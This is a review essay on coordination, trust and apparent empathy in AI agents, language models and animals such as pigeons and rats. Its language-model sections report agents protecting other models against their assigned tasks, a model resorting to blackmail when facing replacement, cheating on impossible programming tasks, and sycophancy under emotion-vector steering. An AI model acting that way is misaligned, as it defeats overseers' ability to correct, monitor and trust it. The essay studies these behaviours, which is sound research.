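Models also played one move at a time, without writing a program. Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3-Max-Thinking and a small Mistral model, playing as Alice, turned on the light regardless of which animal they saw, so the light carried no information. In the same role, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about three times in four. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played best, removing the wall as Alice and declining to guess as Bob when they saw only a light.

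In a later test of four models, pairs from different developers averaged 2.9 and pairs of copies of the same model averaged 4.5, though each pairing played only five games. Gemini 3.1 Pro removed the wall in all 20 of its games as Alice, whereas its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, had relied on the light.

### Wording and reasoning effort

Several models played differently when the signals were renamed or the rules were translated, although neither change alters the payoffs and so neither should affect an agent that reasons from them. When the signals were a red and a blue light instead of "light on" and "light off", GPT models removed the wall more often and the two small models that had played best removed it less often. Translating the rules into German made Qwen3-14B end the game early even more often.

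In another variation, the researchers told each model that its partner was an identical instance of itself. A model with a settled idea of the "natural" code could then have used the light and earned 10. Instead, GPT-5.2 began turning the light on for both animals and removed the wall only about 5% of the time. Knowing that they are copies evidently does not guarantee that two models will share a code.

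More reasoning has mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort, apparently because longer reasoning more often ended in the assumption of a shared convention. Hayler and colleagues see the same decline in Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores of 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 are too noisy to show a trend. Newer models removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer:

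| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

Even at high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. General ability therefore poorly predicts how a model will treat an unfamiliar agent.

### Shared written principles

Developers could agree on general principles without agreeing on a code for any particular game. Hayler and colleagues wrote a short text of such principles, called a coordination-friendly definition, and added it to each model's instructions. It instructs an agent to avoid any action that relies on a signalling convention that could be replaced by an equivalent one, or on roles that two identical players could swap. This is close to a verbal version of other-play, except that the model has to identify the symmetries itself.

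With these principles, all 16 pairings of the four models earned exactly 5 in every game of Cat and Dog. The average score between different models' programs rose from −0.51 to 4.46. Worked examples of good play in three other games were less reliable, and some pairings that received them still averaged −1.

But the principles also discourage useful conventions. In a ten-round version of the game, a pair can develop a code as they play. If Bob's first guess is wrong, the error reveals what the signal meant, and the pair can still earn −10 + 9 × 10 = 80. Revealing the answer every time earns only 50. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 without the principles and 50 with them, and GPT-5.2 fell from 82.7 to 50. In another game, where two agents had to avoid being on a fragile bridge at the same time, the principles sometimes left each waiting for the other to go first.

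In the ten-round game, programs written by different models averaged 25 without the principles and 36 with them. Both averages are below the 50 that the programs could have scored by always revealing. Repetition helps only if both partners adapt in compatible ways.

### Conventions in populations of language models

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (*Science Advances*), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) used the naming game to study how a convention can spread through a whole group. At each step, the program drew two agents at random from a population of 24, and each agent picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent saw only its own last five interactions, and its instructions didn't mention a population.

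The populations settled on a single letter that nobody had chosen for them, within 15 rounds for three of the four models tested. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. But all the agents in a population ran on the same model, either a version of Llama or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had different histories but identical networks, so the experiment is closer to self-play than to an interaction between different developers' models.

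The process resembles the one by which Q-learners settle on a convention. In a test with only the letters Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 repeated a successful letter 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time. Their first choices were almost evenly split, but by the third interaction they favoured M. An agent that had played M against Q, then Q against M, chose M next with probability 0.85. With the letters swapped throughout, it chose Q with probability 0.45. Small asymmetries like this can push a whole population towards one convention, but a test of a single agent with no history would miss them.

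Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn an established convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) could estimate this share for seven of twelve models, and none fell within the human range of 21 to 25%.

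Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. The original team responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025). When they asked several models about the game, every answer described two players and no wider population. A model that reproduced a two-player game would keep its first successful letter, which would stop the population from agreeing. A memorised outcome also would not explain why a committed minority can overturn the result.

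The reply makes a memorised outcome unlikely, but the models could still have learned from training data to repeat what works and change what doesn't. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept this, and argue that these habits don't determine which letter a group adopts. But in large populations, the model may determine the choice. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes later simulations by Flint and colleagues, based on word choices measured in real models. Above a certain population size, all groups that started from the same conditions and reached agreement chose the same word. The outcome then reflects the model's leanings more than the group's history, so it is less like a convention in Lewis's sense.

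Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (*Who Is the Influencer?*, 2026) mixed different models in one population. They gave each model a meaningless label, filled each agent's memory with its model's label, and offered no reward for agreement. Within each of seven model families, the strongest model's label won most often. When 12 agents ran on a larger Claude model and 12 on a smaller one, the population adopted the larger model's label in 81% of trials. The researchers suggest that larger models follow the majority label in their memory more closely, so their choices stay consistent for longer.

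In a population that combined Google's Gemma with two generations of Alibaba's Qwen, all of similar size, the three models' labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of trials. Models from different developers can therefore reach agreement without one model clearly leading. However, these agents could receive one another's labels many times, which Alice and Bob cannot do in a single round.

### Repeated games between rival models

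In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Most tournaments had 24 agents: two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. Agents that scored well left more copies in the next phase. The payoffs were the 3, 1, 5 and 0 used earlier, and each game had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round.

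With these payoffs, cooperating with tit-for-tat was the better choice in the first two conditions but not in the third. The models were given the payoffs, the chance of the game ending and the history of the game, and were told to maximise their total score.

Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models stayed cooperative, which made them do badly among hostile opponents. Claude 3 Haiku, which took part only in the last tournament, was even more cooperative and the most likely to resume cooperation after a defection, yet it did better than OpenAI's model when the two met. The models were small and are now old, and the researchers ran each main condition only once, so the differences may not hold for the companies' current models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also reports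 differences in cooperation across providers and model generations.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models reasoned about the game rather than recalling a strategy, because the random endings and mixed opponents made the best strategy hard to look up. The models' written explanations often mention how long the game might last and what strategy the opponent seems to follow. But textbooks also advise players to cooperate more when the future matters more, and to watch for tit-for-tat. A model could apply that advice to a new opponent without having seen the same tournament. It is hard to distinguish recalling general principles from reasoning about the specific game here, and the models may well have done both.

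Models that are willing to cooperate can still have trouble solving problems together. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) gave 32 models mazes to solve alone or in pairs. Models that did well alone often did worse when paired with an identical copy. In pairs of different models, the result depended heavily on which model spoke first, and weaker models did much better when a stronger one took the first steps.

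### Rapport and reported trust

Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2026), in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, tested whether friendly conversation makes one model rely more on another. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 but paired each model only with itself, so their results don't cover trust between models from different developers.

The researchers tried to build trust through three turns of small talk, through a friendly conversation written in advance, or through instructions describing an existing relationship, such as a long collaboration. Some trials combined the instructions with small talk. The small talk was not spontaneous, since prompts in the paper's 2025 version gave the trustee the goal of building rapport. The researchers then measured trust in three ways:

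| Measure | What the trustor did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Answered 18 questions designed for people in close relationships | GPT-4o and Gemini reported more faith in the trustee; DeepSeek's answers barely changed |
| Investment games | Chose how much of $10, $1,000 or $100,000 to send | Gemini sent more; DeepSeek often sent less when the stakes were higher |
| Persuasion | Answered a question again after the trustee argued against its original answer | All the methods led to more changed answers |

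The models' reported trust was a poor guide to their behaviour. Across 24 variants of the trust-building methods, those that increased reported faith more tended to increase investment less when the budget was $1,000 (a rank correlation of −0.54). Reported faith was also only weakly related to persuasion.

The persuasion result is the most worrying. The trustee's argument was identical in each condition, so the difference came from the context. However, the baseline had no earlier conversation, so part of the effect might come from having any conversation, friendly or not.

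The investments would count as trust-like behaviour only if they also responded to evidence about the trustee. Rapport changed how much the models relied on their partners, but friendly talk, such as the discussion of digital art in one of the conversations, is almost no evidence of whether a partner will return money.

### Solidarity or human training data

In 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz found that AI agents sometimes acted to preserve other models, even when this conflicted with their assigned task and nobody had told them to. The Axios article *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* reports several interpretations of this "peer-preservation".

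One possible explanation is solidarity, meaning that models favour other models because they are of the same kind. If this were a general tendency, it should appear elsewhere. Payne and Alloui-Cros's results count against it, since Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, including OpenAI's models. The failures in Cat and Dog are weak evidence either way, because the players share every reward and need a common code more than goodwill.

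Buyl and colleagues tested this more directly with a variant of their instructions that told the trustor only that it was talking to another AI. Persuasion rose by about one percentage point and reported faith didn't change, so they concluded that knowing the partner is an AI doesn't increase trust. Yet investment rose by about 12 points with budgets of $10 and $1,000. This could reflect favour towards other AI systems, but the baseline had no such instructions, so the two conditions differed in more than the partner's identity.

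John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai gave Axios a different explanation: the models learned from human writing, and people tend to protect others. A 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog likewise describes language models as actors or authors that can simulate characters. On this view, a model in a story about a threatened colleague may continue it as a loyal character would. This fits the finding that small changes in wording altered the models' play, and it requires no special tie between AI systems. Critics add that the models may have recognised the situation as a simulation.

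The weakness of this explanation is that it could account for almost any result after the fact, since human writing also contains betrayal and indifference. It also addresses only where the behaviour comes from, and a tendency learned from stories could still be stable and make a model an unreliable monitor of other models. Yujin Potter, who co-wrote the study, says that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome without implying a motive.

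The training-data explanation is better supported than solidarity, mainly because solidarity requires models to favour other AI systems, which the other experiments don't consistently show. An experiment could test the two explanations by keeping the story the same and varying whether another model, a human colleague or an animal is under threat. Models acting out of solidarity would protect the other model more, while models with a general habit of protecting sympathetic characters would protect all three about equally.

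## Whether cooperation is evidence of empathy

An agent that waits for a slow partner or passes it food behaves much as a considerate person would. It is tempting to infer that the agent shares its partner's feelings, or at least cares how the partner fares. That inference needs three further premises:

1. The agent responds to its partner's condition, not just to a cue that usually goes with it.
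2. The partner's condition matters to the agent apart from any effect on the agent's own reward.
3. The agent feels something about the partner's condition.

Silencing the "hold" units in the nose-poke agents gave good evidence that the agents respond to their partner's position. But each agent earned its own reward by waiting, so the experiment couldn't show whether its partner's success also mattered to it. Most cooperative tasks have this limitation because the helper benefits too. Even if a partner's welfare does matter to an agent, the agent might still feel nothing, since a designer can make it matter by adding one term to the reward.

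### Coupling one agent's needs to another's

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, added such a term and compared agents with and without it. Each agent has an energy level that it learns to keep near a target. Its "drive" D measures how far that level is from the target, and its reward is proportional to how much D falls at each step.

The simplest task imitates experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and at each step either eats or passes food to the other, the Partner, which can do nothing for itself. An agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy at each step unless it gets food, and then stays low until it does. The episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps. In some versions the Possessor's drive also included the Partner's:

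D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

| Version | Possessor observes the Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food; short episodes |
| "Cognitive empathy" | Yes | No | Much the same |
| "Affective empathy" | No | Yes | Passed food often, whether or not the Partner needed it; long episodes |
| "Full empathy" | Yes | Yes | Passed food more selectively, when the Partner was low; long episodes |

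An agent's drive is 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, a difference of about 2.94. Suppose the Possessor's energy is high and the Partner's is low. If the Possessor eats, its energy is certain to stay high. If it passes the food, the Partner's drive falls by 2.94, but the Possessor has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, which raises its own expected drive by 0.29. If the Possessor gives the Partner's drive a weight of w, passing is better over the next step when 2.94w is greater than 0.29, or when w is above about 0.1. Passing is therefore the better choice at a weight of 0.5 but not at zero.

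The failure of "cognitive empathy" therefore follows from the reward, as Yoshida and Man's analysis of the task suggests. The result is still useful because these agents had accurate information about another's need and learned to ignore it. The agents with full coupling, whose reward also depended on the other's need, learned to use that information.

In an earlier version of the work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Yoshida and Man infer that agents need some motivation beyond their own homeostasis to become prosocial. That is true in the food-sharing task, where the Partner can never return a favour, but not in general, since selfish agents learned to cooperate in repeated games where their partners could reciprocate. In another of Yoshida and Man's tasks, both agents could move and either might have an accident and need feeding, so an agent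 that helped might later be helped in return. Agents without coupling still didn't learn to help. But an agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and at a discount factor of 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts for only 37% of its value, so the prospect of being rescued was a weak incentive to help.

The researchers also tried withholding the Partner's energy level. Each agent instead displayed five numbers, its "emotional expression", which a fixed network calculated from its energy. The Possessor learned to work out its own energy from its own display, and then applied the same decoder to the Partner's display. They tested this in a row of five squares along which the Possessor had to carry the food:

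| Version | Average survival with a trained decoder (steps) | With an untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded display as an observation only | 342 | 295 |
| Decoded drive in the reward only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

A Partner that starts at the target and never eats reaches the fatal limit after about 333 steps, so the agents in the top row hardly fed their Partners. The decoder works because both agents have the same expression network, which agents from different developers may not share. Coupling helped even when the decoder was untrained and its readings of the Partner were presumably poor. An agent may help because its reward depends on a number that improves when the Partner eats, even if that number is inaccurate.

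The term "affective empathy" overstates what this mechanism does. The Possessor's reward depends on the Partner's drive, but the Possessor's own energy doesn't fall when the Partner's does. The experiments show that this dependence is enough to make the Possessor help, but they don't measure whether the Possessor feels anything.

### Gifts and similar payoffs

Some systems that their designers describe as empathetic respond to something other than a partner's need. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, present LASE, a method in which agents give away part of their reward. The fraction w that an agent gives to a particular partner is

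w = [Q(what the partner did) − average Q over what the partner might have done] / M

Here Q is the agent's estimate of its own return, with everyone else's actions held fixed. The average uses the agent's prediction of the partner's behaviour, which the agent makes by simulating what the partner can see. M scales the result, and negative values become zero.

In a prisoner's dilemma between two agents, this means that an agent that expects its partner to cooperate with probability p gives the partner a fraction 1 − p of its reward if the partner cooperates and nothing if the partner defects. A partner that cooperates receives half of the agent's reward if the agent put the probability of cooperation at 50%, and a tenth if the agent put it at 90%. Kong and colleagues compare this to the pleasure people take in help from someone they had thought unkind.

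Standard actor-critic learners without gifts learned to defect, while LASE agents learned to cooperate about 93% of the time. They may have stopped short of 100% because the gifts that make cooperation worthwhile shrink as cooperation becomes predictable. In a version of the river-cleaning game, one of four LASE agents did all the cleaning, earned nothing directly and received the most gifts. When a LASE agent played with three selfish learners instead, its gifts led one of them to start cleaning.

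Kong and colleagues also replaced the agent's predictions about its partner with equal probabilities for every action. Performance fell only slightly, and the average gift in the river game rose from 0.346 to 0.457. Perspective-taking let the agents cooperate with smaller gifts, but the gifts themselves seem to account for most of the cooperation.

Since Q measures the agent's own return, a LASE agent rewards partners for what they do for it. A partner in distress that had done nothing for the agent would receive nothing. This is closer to reciprocity than to empathy. Kong and colleagues showed, using fixed partners, that the agents can tell cooperators from defectors, which is consistent with reciprocity.

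The Adaptive Empathetic Learner (AEL), from Chen and Wang (2019), in *Reaching Cooperation using Emerging Empathy and Counter-empathy*, bases empathy on similar payoffs. Each agent compares its last n rewards, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, with its partner's:

λ = 1 − (2/√n) × distance between the two lists of rewards

It then tries to maximise its own reward plus λ times its partner's. A positive λ is "empathy" and a negative one "counter-empathy". With n = 2, as in the experiments, and the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, the values after two identical rounds are:

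| In both rounds | λ | Agent's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Agent defected, partner cooperated | −1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Agent cooperated, partner defected | −1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Both defected | 1 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 |

An agent now gains more from mutual cooperation than from exploiting its partner, but it still does better to defect against a defector. Two AEL agents learned to cooperate within a few rounds, while two Q-learners mostly defected. An AEL agent also stopped cooperating with a partner that turned hostile.

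However, the comparison doesn't isolate empathy, because Chen and Wang did not test AEL without the λ term. AEL also explores differently from Q-learning, favouring actions that have produced a high utility at least once. This optimism can help independent learners coordinate even if they have no regard for each other.

The formula also has strange consequences if one takes "empathy" literally. Two agents that ruin each other have the maximum λ. A prosperous agent with a destitute partner has a λ of −1, so it counts the partner's losses as its own gains, although a compassionate person would be most concerned in that case. AEL promotes equality. In a hunting game, AEL agents paired strong hunters with weak ones and Q-learners did not, but pairing strong with strong and weak with weak would have produced the same total catch. AEL agents also have to observe their partners' rewards, a requirement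 that *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) aims to remove.

### Guilt as a self-imposed cost

Guilt is easier to build than empathy, at least in outline. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023; journal version 2025) models guilt as a counter that rises by one when an agent defects. If the counter reaches the agent's threshold, the agent takes a payoff penalty γ to lower it. Some agents have a threshold of zero and take the penalty after any defection, while others have an infinite threshold and never take it.

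The population began with six strategies, including guilt-free agents that always cooperated and guilt-free agents that always defected. The most successful guilty strategy defects at first, pays γ only if its partner is also paying for a defection, and then cooperates. Checking the partner's guilt has its own cost, γₛ. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma where cooperating costs c and gives the partner b, this strategy is more likely to displace constant defection than the reverse if

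γ + 11γₛ < 9(b − c).

With b = 2 and c = 1, the right-hand side is 9. But γ must also be greater than c, or agents that take the guilt penalty and keep defecting have the advantage. The penalty must therefore be large enough to make changing behaviour worthwhile, but not so large that the agent would be better off without guilt.

When every agent could meet every other, guilt spread only if the cost of checking was low, and it did best when γ was close to c. Guilt did much better on a grid of 900 agents, each with four neighbours. With b = 2 and a low cost of checking, the guilty strategy dominated for values of γ from about 1 to 8. But at b = 4, the guilt-free cooperators took over across a wide range of costs. Someone who saw only the cooperation could not have told whether guilt caused it.

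These agents copy neighbours that score well instead of learning from reward. The simulations start with guilt already present, so they show when it can survive but not how it might arise. The philosopher Sarita Rosenstock cautions in Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?* that a present-day chatbot loses practically nothing by apologizing. The simulated guilt is credible because the agent gives up points, but in the program it consists only of a counter, a deduction of points and a change of strategy. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026) applies guilt to the rewards of learning agents.

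### The robot with a "glimmer of empathy"

*Robot Displays a Glimmer of Empathy to a Partner Robot* (Evarts, 2021), a press release from Columbia University's engineering school, describes a robot programmed to drive towards any green circle it could see in a small playpen. A tall red box sometimes hid a circle from the robot, which then went to another circle or stayed put. A second system, which could see all the circles, watched the robot for two hours. It could then predict the robot's goal and path from the first few video frames in 98 cases out of 100. The engineers had not built an empathy term into this system or told it that the box blocked the robot's view.

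Boyuan Chen, who led the study, said that the observer's ability to put itself in its partner's shoes was "perhaps a primitive form of empathy". It was at most perspective-taking. The observer only watched the robot and produced images of what the robot would do next. It could not help, and the release describes nothing that the observer stood to gain or lose by whether the robot found its circle.

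The result may not even require perspective-taking. The observer could have learned that the robot doesn't drive to circles on the far side of a box, without representing what the robot sees. Replacing the box with a transparent one of the same shape would test this. An observer that had learned only about boxes would predict that the robot ignores the circle, while one that represented lines of sight would predict that the robot drives to it. Hod Lipson, who runs the laboratory, warned that machines able to anticipate how people think might also learn to manipulate them.

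### Emotion representations in language models

Language models allow a more direct look at emotion, because researchers can search a network for representations of particular emotions and then alter them. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. They had the model write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion.
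2. They averaged the network's activity over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions. After some cleaning, this gave an "emotion vector" for each.
3. They measured how strongly each vector was active when the model processed other texts.
4. They added or subtracted vectors while the model was working, which is called steering, and observed what it did.

Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, objects that studies of emotion in language models use texts with explicit emotion words, so they may have found only detectors for words like "devastated". This is a fair objection to some of the work, but *Do LLMs “Feel”?* used input texts without emotion words, and Sofroniew and colleagues give a counterexample. In it, a user writes that they feel great after taking Tylenol for pain and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose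 was 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg, although the rest of the message was the same, so it was tracking the danger of the situation rather than the user's cheerful mood.

The vectors also influence behaviour. In one test, an early version of the model played an assistant at a company that was about to replace it, and it discovered that the executive in charge was having an affair. It resorted to blackmail in 22% of trials. Slight steering changed that figure a great deal:

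| Vector | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" | 72% | 0% |
| "Calm" | 0% | 66% |

In programming tasks that had no honest solution, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly against "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered strongly towards it. Its text sometimes showed no sign of desperation even when it was steered towards "desperate", so the emotional tone of an agent's messages can be a poor guide to what is influencing it.

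Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that they don't imply any subjective experience. They also found that the model represents the current speaker's emotions separately from the other party's, and that it uses the same representations for users, assistants and fictional characters. It can therefore represent the other party as sad without representing the current speaker as sad, which is enough for recognising emotion but not for affective empathy.

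The "loving" vector became more active just before the model replied in all the scenarios the researchers used to compare the two speakers. Steering towards it made the model more sycophantic. In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters and was now afraid to paint. The unsteered model politely disagreed and suggested a way to test the idea. With the "loving" vector added, it told the user that the ability was "a profound gift". Someone concerned for this user would be unlikely to encourage the belief that was frightening them, so the vector seems to produce warmth more reliably than concern.

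In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) doubt that even "functional emotions" is the right term. They argue that an emotion both interprets a situation and reorganises how a creature deals with it. Fear, for instance, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a while. They accept that Claude detects emotional significance flexibly, but argue that a consistent vector for each emotion looks more like a learned concept than an emotion, because people's brain activity varies between instances of the same emotion. They also find no narrowed attention, faster decisions or lasting shift in motivation in Claude.

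Goldenberg and Gross's point about duration is strong, since Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a persistent emotional state and didn't find one. (The model might instead retrieve the relevant emotion from earlier text whenever it needs it.) Goldenberg and Gross are less convincing when they deny the other changes. Steering altered which activities the model preferred, which looks like a shift in motivation. They infer from the network's fixed computational structure, not from measurements, that attention doesn't change. But the weight a language model gives each earlier word depends on its current activity, so a fixed structure doesn't rule out such changes.

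Both sides leave conscious feeling out of their arguments. Goldenberg and Gross don't consider it necessary for emotion, so a model that met their standard might still feel nothing. These experiments also didn't involve cooperation between agents. To find out whether a "guilty" or "loving" representation contributes to cooperation, researchers could measure and steer the same vectors while two models play a repeated game.

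### Four tests for an agent that waits

Experiments can do more to establish whether a partner's welfare matters to an agent. Consider one that waits near its port until its partner arrives, because both earn a reward if they poke together. It may have learned to wait whenever it observes a certain cue. It may have a partner model and wait because it predicts when the partner will be ready. Or it may also be concerned for the partner, in the sense that the partner's reward counts for it in addition to its own. All three possibilities predict waiting in the original task, but they differ when the task changes:

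| Change | Learned cues | Partner model | Concern for the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent now earns a reward for every poke, but the partner still needs a match | Waits from habit, then stops as it learns | Stops once it learns that it no longer needs the partner | Keeps waiting |
| A slower partner with different habits replaces the old one | Waits at the wrong moments until it has retrained | Adjusts after some experience of the new partner | Helps the new partner too, unless its concern was only for the old one |
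| Waiting costs more than the agent's own reward | Stops after enough losses | Stops | Keeps waiting if the partner's gain counts for enough |
| The partner is about to suffer a penalty that the agent could prevent for free | No consistent response | May predict how the partner will react, but has no reason to prevent it | Prevents the penalty |

Varying the penalty for waiting can also measure how strong the concern is. If a matched poke is worth 4 to each agent, a selfish agent should stop waiting when the penalty exceeds 4. An agent that gives its partner's reward a weight of 0.5, as in Yoshida and Man's formula, should keep waiting until the penalty exceeds 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. Waiting at a penalty of 5 would therefore be evidence of concern.

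The agent must keep learning during these tests, because one with a frozen policy might keep waiting out of habit. The free-help test also needs a control, because an agent indifferent to the penalty may sometimes by chance press the button that prevents it. Experimenters should therefore compare how often the agent presses that button with how often it presses one that does nothing. Replacing the partner mainly helps distinguish an agent that responds to cues from one that models its partner, and reveals little about whether the agent cares about its partner.

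The nose-poke experiments came close to the test in the top row when only one mouse in a pair needed matching pokes. The other mouse apparently did little to accommodate its partner, but it may not have known that its partner depended on it, so failing the test doesn't prove a lack of concern.

The formulas for the built-in mechanisms suggest that they would produce different results. Yoshida and Man's fully coupled agents should give up a moderate amount of reward to help a partner and should prevent harm to it. A LASE agent would have no reason to protect a partner that had never done anything for it, and an AEL agent that was much better off than its partner could count the harm as a gain. The harm test is harder to interpret with language models, since a model might prevent the penalty because a caring character in a story would.

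An agent that passed the tests of cost and free help would give some weight to its partner's welfare. In Yoshida and Man's agents, that weight is the 0.5 that multiplies the Partner's drive. Every row of the table would be the same whether or not the agent felt distress.

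## Explanations that need no inner attitude, and the replies

Psychologists had a similar argument about animals before anyone trained pairs of neural networks. In 1978 Sue Savage-Rumbaugh, Duane Rumbaugh and Sally Boysen reported that two chimpanzees had used symbols to exchange information about hidden food. Epstein (1981), in *On Pigeons and People*, objected that the three researchers credited the chimpanzees with intentions and knowledge instead of describing what the animals had learned in training. He wanted a deflationary account, which explains apparently social or emotional behaviour without assuming any feeling or attitude towards the partner. To support his objection, he and two colleagues taught pigeons to do something similar.

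### Two pigeons and a hidden colour

Epstein, Lanza and Skinner (1980), in *Symbolic Communication Between Two Pigeons (Columba livia domestica)*, trained two hungry birds, Jack and Jill, separately for five weeks. Jill learned to name a red, green or yellow light by pecking R, G or Y, and then to look for the light behind a curtain. Jack learned the reverse task, choosing the colour that matched a letter. The researchers then put the birds side by side with a clear partition between them. A complete exchange went as follows:

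1. Jack pecks a key marked "WHAT COLOR?".
2. Jill looks behind the curtain and pecks the letter for the colour there.
3. Jack pecks a key marked "THANK YOU", which gives Jill food.
4. Jack pecks the colour that the letter stands for and gets food if it is the right one.

If both birds pecked at random, both would be right in 1/3 × 1/3 = 11% of trials. In their first session together, they succeeded in more than half. That session was a kind of cross-play, since the birds had never worked together, but their trainers had taught them the same code. After five days of living together in the chamber, they succeeded in over 90%. When the researchers covered Jill's letters, Jack's accuracy fell to 30%, about the rate expected from guessing among three colours.

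Epstein and colleagues call this a "sustained and natural conversation", and then explain it without assuming that the birds are conversing. Jack pecks "WHAT COLOR?" because a letter reliably lights up afterwards, and the letter is his cue for the two pecks that bring him food. One of those pecks is on the "THANK YOU" key, so gratitude isn't needed to explain it. Jill answers because answering has brought food before. Unlike the learners in signalling games, the birds didn't have to find a code for themselves.

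The same account covers dishonesty. In *"Lying" in the Pigeon* (1982), Lanza, Starr and Skinner rewarded reports of red more generously than reports of yellow or green, and both birds for a time reported other colours as red. A bird that meant to mislead its partner would need some grasp of what the partner would conclude. One could test for this by letting the partner see the colour. A bird that responds only to the reward should go on reporting red, while one that means to mislead should stop, since the partner can no longer be fooled.

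Savage-Rumbaugh and Rumbaugh replied in *Requisites of Symbolic Communication* (1980) that their chimpanzees had done more than the pigeons. Each pigeon had learned one fixed sequence, whereas the chimpanzees used the same symbols to name a food, ask for it and answer a request, and could take either role. Pigeons could learn both roles too. Epstein describes a follow-up in which he and Skinner taught each bird the other's part, removed the partition and left one bird alone with both panels. Within about 20 minutes, and with no further training, it had begun to use the letters as reminders. It checked the hidden colour, pecked the matching letter, walked across and looked back at the lit letter before choosing a colour.

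The chimpanzees' use of symbols across tasks is harder to match. In another experiment from 1980, Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues taught the chimpanzees Sherman and Austin to classify a few objects as "food" or "tool". The pair then correctly classified almost all of the other symbols they knew, without being taught their categories. A drilled sequence of responses can't produce these answers, because it includes no response to the new question. The symbols must have been connected to something the chimpanzees knew about the objects.

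Behaviourists think their kind of explanation still applies to the chimpanzees. Hixson (1998), in *Ape Language Research*, argues that apes learn small vocabularies much as human infants do, and that considerable evidence supports a behavioural approach to language. He also notes that ape-language researchers describe each other's results in behavioural terms but resist such descriptions of their own.

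The pigeon experiment shows that a history of rewards is enough to produce such an exchange, but not that the chimpanzees' exchange came about in the same way. The psychologist Gordon Gallup raised this objection to a related experiment in which Epstein's group trained pigeons to use mirrors. In *Columban Simulation Project 2.0*, Scarf and Colombo (2020) suggest that experimenters should make a better comparison by checking whether two species make the same errors and run into the same limits, as well as whether both succeed. After learning to order small numbers of shapes, monkeys and pigeons both chose correctly on about 74% of pairs with new, larger numbers. Both were also slower and less accurate when two numbers were close together, which is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the matching scores.

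### Trapped rats and trapped ants

The dispute over why rats rescue each other concerns motive more directly. Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011), in *Helping a cagemate in need*, placed a free rat in an arena with a cagemate shut in a narrow container, which the free rat could open by tipping over the door. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to do this within minutes. Only 5 of 40 control rats learned to open a container that was empty or held a toy rat, even though some had a free cagemate behind a screen.

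The rats came to open the door in a consistent way and stopped freezing when it fell, so they evidently expected the result. Two further tests dealt with rival motives:

- In one, the door let the trapped rat out into a separate arena, so the two could not meet. Nine rats that had already learned to open the door went on doing so for a cagemate, but eventually gave up on an empty container.
- In the other, a second container held five chocolate chips. Rats opened both containers about equally fast, and the freed cagemate ate 1.5 of the chips on average.

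Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues conclude that the simplest explanation is that rats act to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat". A rat that opens the door to relieve its own discomfort may share its cagemate's distress, but it need not care how the cagemate fares. The researchers think empathy is the likely motive but accept that nobody can prove the motive of an animal that doesn't speak.

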